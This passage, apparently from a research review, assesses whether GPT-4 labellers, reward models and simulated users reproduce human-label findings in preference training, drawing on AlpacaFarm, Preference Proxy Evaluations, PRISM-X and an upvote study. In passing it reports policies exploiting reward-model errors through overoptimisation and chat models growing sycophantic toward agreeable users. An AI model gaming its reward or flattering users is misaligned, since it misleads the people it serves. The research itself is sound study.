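Using GPT-4 as the only labeller and judge led to a different conclusion about training, however. With human labels, the win rates of PPO and best-of-n rose at first and then fell while the learned reward kept rising, as in Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments. The 13 annotators with flipped labels produced the same pattern. With GPT-4 alone, the win rate did not fall, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, although people had ranked PPO higher. A researcher who relied on this simulation would have optimised for too long and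 chosen the wrong method.

An agreement rate measures how often a labeller agrees with the majority, but not whether their disagreements are consistent. Suppose one labeller always prefers answers with bullet points, and therefore disagrees with the majority on 35% of pairs. A second labeller shares the majority's taste but is so tired that they answer 70% of the pairs at random, so they also disagree on 35%. A reward model can learn the first labeller's rule almost perfectly because it is the same every time. The second labeller provides useful information on only 30% of the pairs, so a reward model trained on their choices will make more mistakes, and a search through 1,024 responses is likely to find some of those mistakes.

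GPT-4 resembled the first labeller, and people were closer to the second. Dubois and colleagues measured variability as how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of labels | Variability | Did the win rate eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prompt | 10% | No |
| 13 annotators, no flips | 26% | No |
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Yes |
| 13 annotators, 25% flips | 43% | Yes |

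When GPT-4 supplies the preference labels, its differences from human preferences are label errors, and an evaluation that also uses GPT-4 as the judge does not reveal them. Human annotators are inconsistent, which adds estimation error that the policy can exploit.

The simulation's success at reproducing overoptimisation is less impressive because the team tuned it to do so. They tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% and chose 25% because it was the lowest that made the win rate fall. The flips also caused most of the effect. Adding them to the single GPT-4 labeller made its win rate fall too, while the 13 annotators without flips showed no decline. The final version was more variable than the crowdworkers it imitated. It may have needed the extra variability because people's inconsistency includes real differences in taste, which may be harder to learn from than random flips.

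The settings did not carry over either. The best KL penalty β for PPO was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. Dubois and colleagues attribute this partly to the scale of the learned rewards, since multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. A developer can therefore use the simulation to choose a method but has to tune that method again on human data. Xu and colleagues' results on HH show how much a poor choice of β can reduce performance.

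Finally, the team had people judge PPO models trained on each kind of label. The model trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons with Davinci003, no better than the starting model's 44%. The model trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, and the one trained on human labels won 55%. So the noisy labels were better for comparing methods but worse for training a model people would like. A researcher who wants to know how a method will behave with human labellers needs labels about as inconsistent as human ones, while a developer who wants a good model should avoid adding errors.

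### Which reward models teach what people prefer

AlpacaFarm compared training methods while keeping the source of the labels fixed. In 2024, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, kept the training method fixed and compared sources of labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each of nine reward models selected a chosen and a rejected response for every prompt. The team used DPO to train the same model separately on each reward model's labels. They then put the nine trained models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard alongside three untrained ones and collected 12,190 blind votes from users.

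The team wanted to find out which tests of a reward model predict the quality of the policy trained on its labels. They scored the reward models on 16,038 earlier human votes on responses from 20 chat models. Accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor. The rank correlation between the reward model's ordering of the 20 chat models and the users' ordering had almost no relation to the trained policy's quality. The table gives examples, with both test scores measured on the harder prompts.

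| Reward model that labelled the pairs | Accuracy on single votes | Rank correlation over 20 models | Arena score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before DPO) | – | – | 1178 |

The Skywork reward model ranked the chat models almost perfectly, but DPO on its labels did not improve Llama. A reward model can rank chat models well if it is right on average, because its mistakes on individual responses largely cancel over hundreds of comparisons. DPO, however, learns from the individual pairs, including the mislabeled ones. A high correlation between system rankings, like AlpacaFarm's 0.98, is therefore good evidence that a proxy can judge systems but weak evidence that it can label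 training data.

Llama scored slightly lower after training with four of the nine reward models, although the differences were within the margin of error. The best reward model raised its score by 38 points, which on the usual Arena scale means winning about 55% of votes against the original. The training method was the same each time, so the choice of reward model determined whether preference training helped.

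Wen and colleagues had also found that more accurate reward models tend to give better policies, though they used gold reward models in place of people. Frick and colleagues found a correlation with human votes of up to 0.80 when they used each reward model's accuracy in its weakest category of prompt instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. But they tested only nine reward models, so a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value as low as about 0.3, and they compared many metrics before arriving at that figure. The earlier votes also came from Chatbot Arena, so both sets of votes may reflect the same preferences about style as well as substance.

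### Simulated users and the people they imitate

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared human and simulated judges person by person. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset about two years earlier. Each person talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. The first was an ordinary Llama chat model. The second had a description of the participant in its prompt. The third was trained on all the PRISM ratings with DPO, and the fourth was trained with a version of DPO that adapts to each person.

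The team then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the demographic details and statements of values they had provided. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them.

| | GPT-4o reads the person's conversations | GPT-4o holds its own conversations | The person's own consistency |
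|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's average preferences | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Picks the person's favourite of four models | 40% | 32% | 69% |
| Orders a pair of models as the person did | 61% | 56% | 79% |

The last row shows the share of pairs ranked in the same order, converted from the paper's Kendall's τ values (0.22, 0.11 and 0.57). The share expected by chance is 50%. Kirk and colleagues measured each person's consistency by comparing their ranking with the scores they gave the models in the same session. People might agree less with themselves a week later, so this is a demanding standard.

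A simulation can match average preferences almost perfectly and still predict individual preferences poorly. If GPT-4o had ignored each profile and drawn a ranking at random from those people gave, it would have matched the average preferences but predicted any one person's barely better than chance. The second version seems to have performed similarly. About a third of people ranked the personalised model first, so always choosing that model would have identified the favourite about as often as GPT-4o did (32%). The correlations also cover only four models, and the first version put the top two in the wrong order.

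Averaging also hid a large position bias. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position best 7% of the time. People's choices were spread almost evenly across positions. The team had randomised the order, so the bias cancelled out over many participants, but it distorted the individual rankings. GPT-4o had shown little position bias in Norman and colleagues' tests on pairs of answers, so low bias on short comparisons does not guarantee low bias on four long conversations.

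The simulated users also behaved differently in conversation. They favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income, while real participants also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. On a ten-point scale of sycophancy, scored by another language model, the simulated users averaged 3.4 and the real ones 1.2. When real users became more agreeable, the models tended to become more sycophantic in the next turn, but with simulated users they became less sycophantic. A simulated test could therefore miss the way users and models reinforce each other's flattery in real conversations. Kirk and colleagues note that their simulation was simple and that more advanced kinds already exist.

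The human results partly support single-turn tests. People's order of preference was the same after the first response as after several exchanges: personalised DPO, ordinary DPO, the original model, and the model with a description in its prompt. The DPO models wrote longer answers, which people tended to prefer. Adjusting for length removed much of ordinary DPO's advantage, but personalised DPO kept a clear lead.

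### Upvotes and preferences

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report an even sharper contrast between synthetic and real data. They collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. For a sample of questions, they asked language models to write an answer aimed at each level. Another model scored every answer for logic, emotional appeal and expressiveness, and they trained a predictor to infer an answer's level from these scores.

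| Predictor trained on | Tested on | Rank correlation | Picks the top answer of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers | Synthetic answers | 0.95 | 90% |
| Real answers | Synthetic answers | 0.76 | 80% |
| Synthetic answers | Real answers | −0.07 | 25% |

A predictor trained on synthetic answers did no better than guessing on real ones. Answers that language models generated for higher engagement contained more claims, evidence and explicit reasoning. Among real answers, popularity was associated with emotional appeal and vivid expression, and had a slightly negative association with explicit logic.

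However, the drop from 0.95 to −0.07 exaggerates the failure. The synthetic levels are easy to predict because a model wrote each answer to fit its level. Real votes are hard to predict from any data, and a predictor that used the same three kinds of score on real answers reached only 0.36, which is the fairer comparison for −0.07.

The study also did not measure preferences in the sense used elsewhere in this field. The synthetic data show what a model changes when asked for a more popular answer, not which of two answers it would choose. The real data are votes, which also depend on when an answer appeared and how many people saw it. Ranking answers within each question removes differences in traffic between questions, but early answers still have an advantage over late ones. Zhang and colleagues treat votes as a sign of engagement and say they are not a direct measure of preference.

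The result was the opposite when the team asked a hundred annotators to compare real answers with AI answers and say which they would rather like or endorse. They preferred the unedited AI answers in 60% of the 134 comparisons (95% interval 52% to 68%), even though they thought the real answer looked more human in 93%. The AI answers made heavy use of explicit logic, which went with lower engagement on the websites, but people still chose them more often. The study is good evidence that a language model's version of a popular answer is a poor guide to online votes, but it does not show that synthetic preference labels fail to match human ones.

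### Which conclusions carried over

The results below come from different kinds of proxy, so counting successes and failures would mean little. In the second row, the task was the proxy, and people supplied all the labels.

| Conclusion tested | Proxy result | Human result | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can learn from comparisons (Christiano and colleagues) | Synthetic labels work on most tasks | Human labels work on most tasks, with up to twice as many needed | Mostly; better on Ant and Enduro, worse on Q\*bert |
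| Fresh labels are unnecessary (Ziegler and colleagues) | Sentiment: no difference | Summaries: fresh labels preferred 64–65% of the time | No, though from single runs |
| A classifier can stand in for people's idea of positive text (Ziegler and colleagues) | PPO raises the classifier's score | People prefer the policy trained on human labels in 77% of contexts | No |
| Which of four preference methods is best (Dubois and colleagues) | PPO, best-of-n, expert iteration, Binary FeedME | Same order | Yes, but not the size of the gains |
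| More optimisation keeps helping (Dubois and colleagues) | One GPT-4 labeller: yes | Win rate rises, then falls | No; 25% flipped labels reproduced the fall |
| Accurate reward models give better policies (Wen and colleagues; Frick and colleagues) | Rank correlation of 0.61–0.75 with gold models | Accuracy is the best predictor of votes, with a correlation of up to 0.80 | Yes, roughly |
| Which of four chat models people prefer on average (Kirk and colleagues) | Fine-tuned models lead | Fine-tuned models lead | Yes (r = 0.98–0.99) |
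| Which model a given person prefers (Kirk and colleagues) | GPT-4o names the favourite 32–40% of the time | People match their own choice 69% of the time | Only slightly |
| What makes an answer popular (Zhang and colleagues) | Explicit reasoning | Emotional appeal and vivid expression | No, but votes measure engagement |
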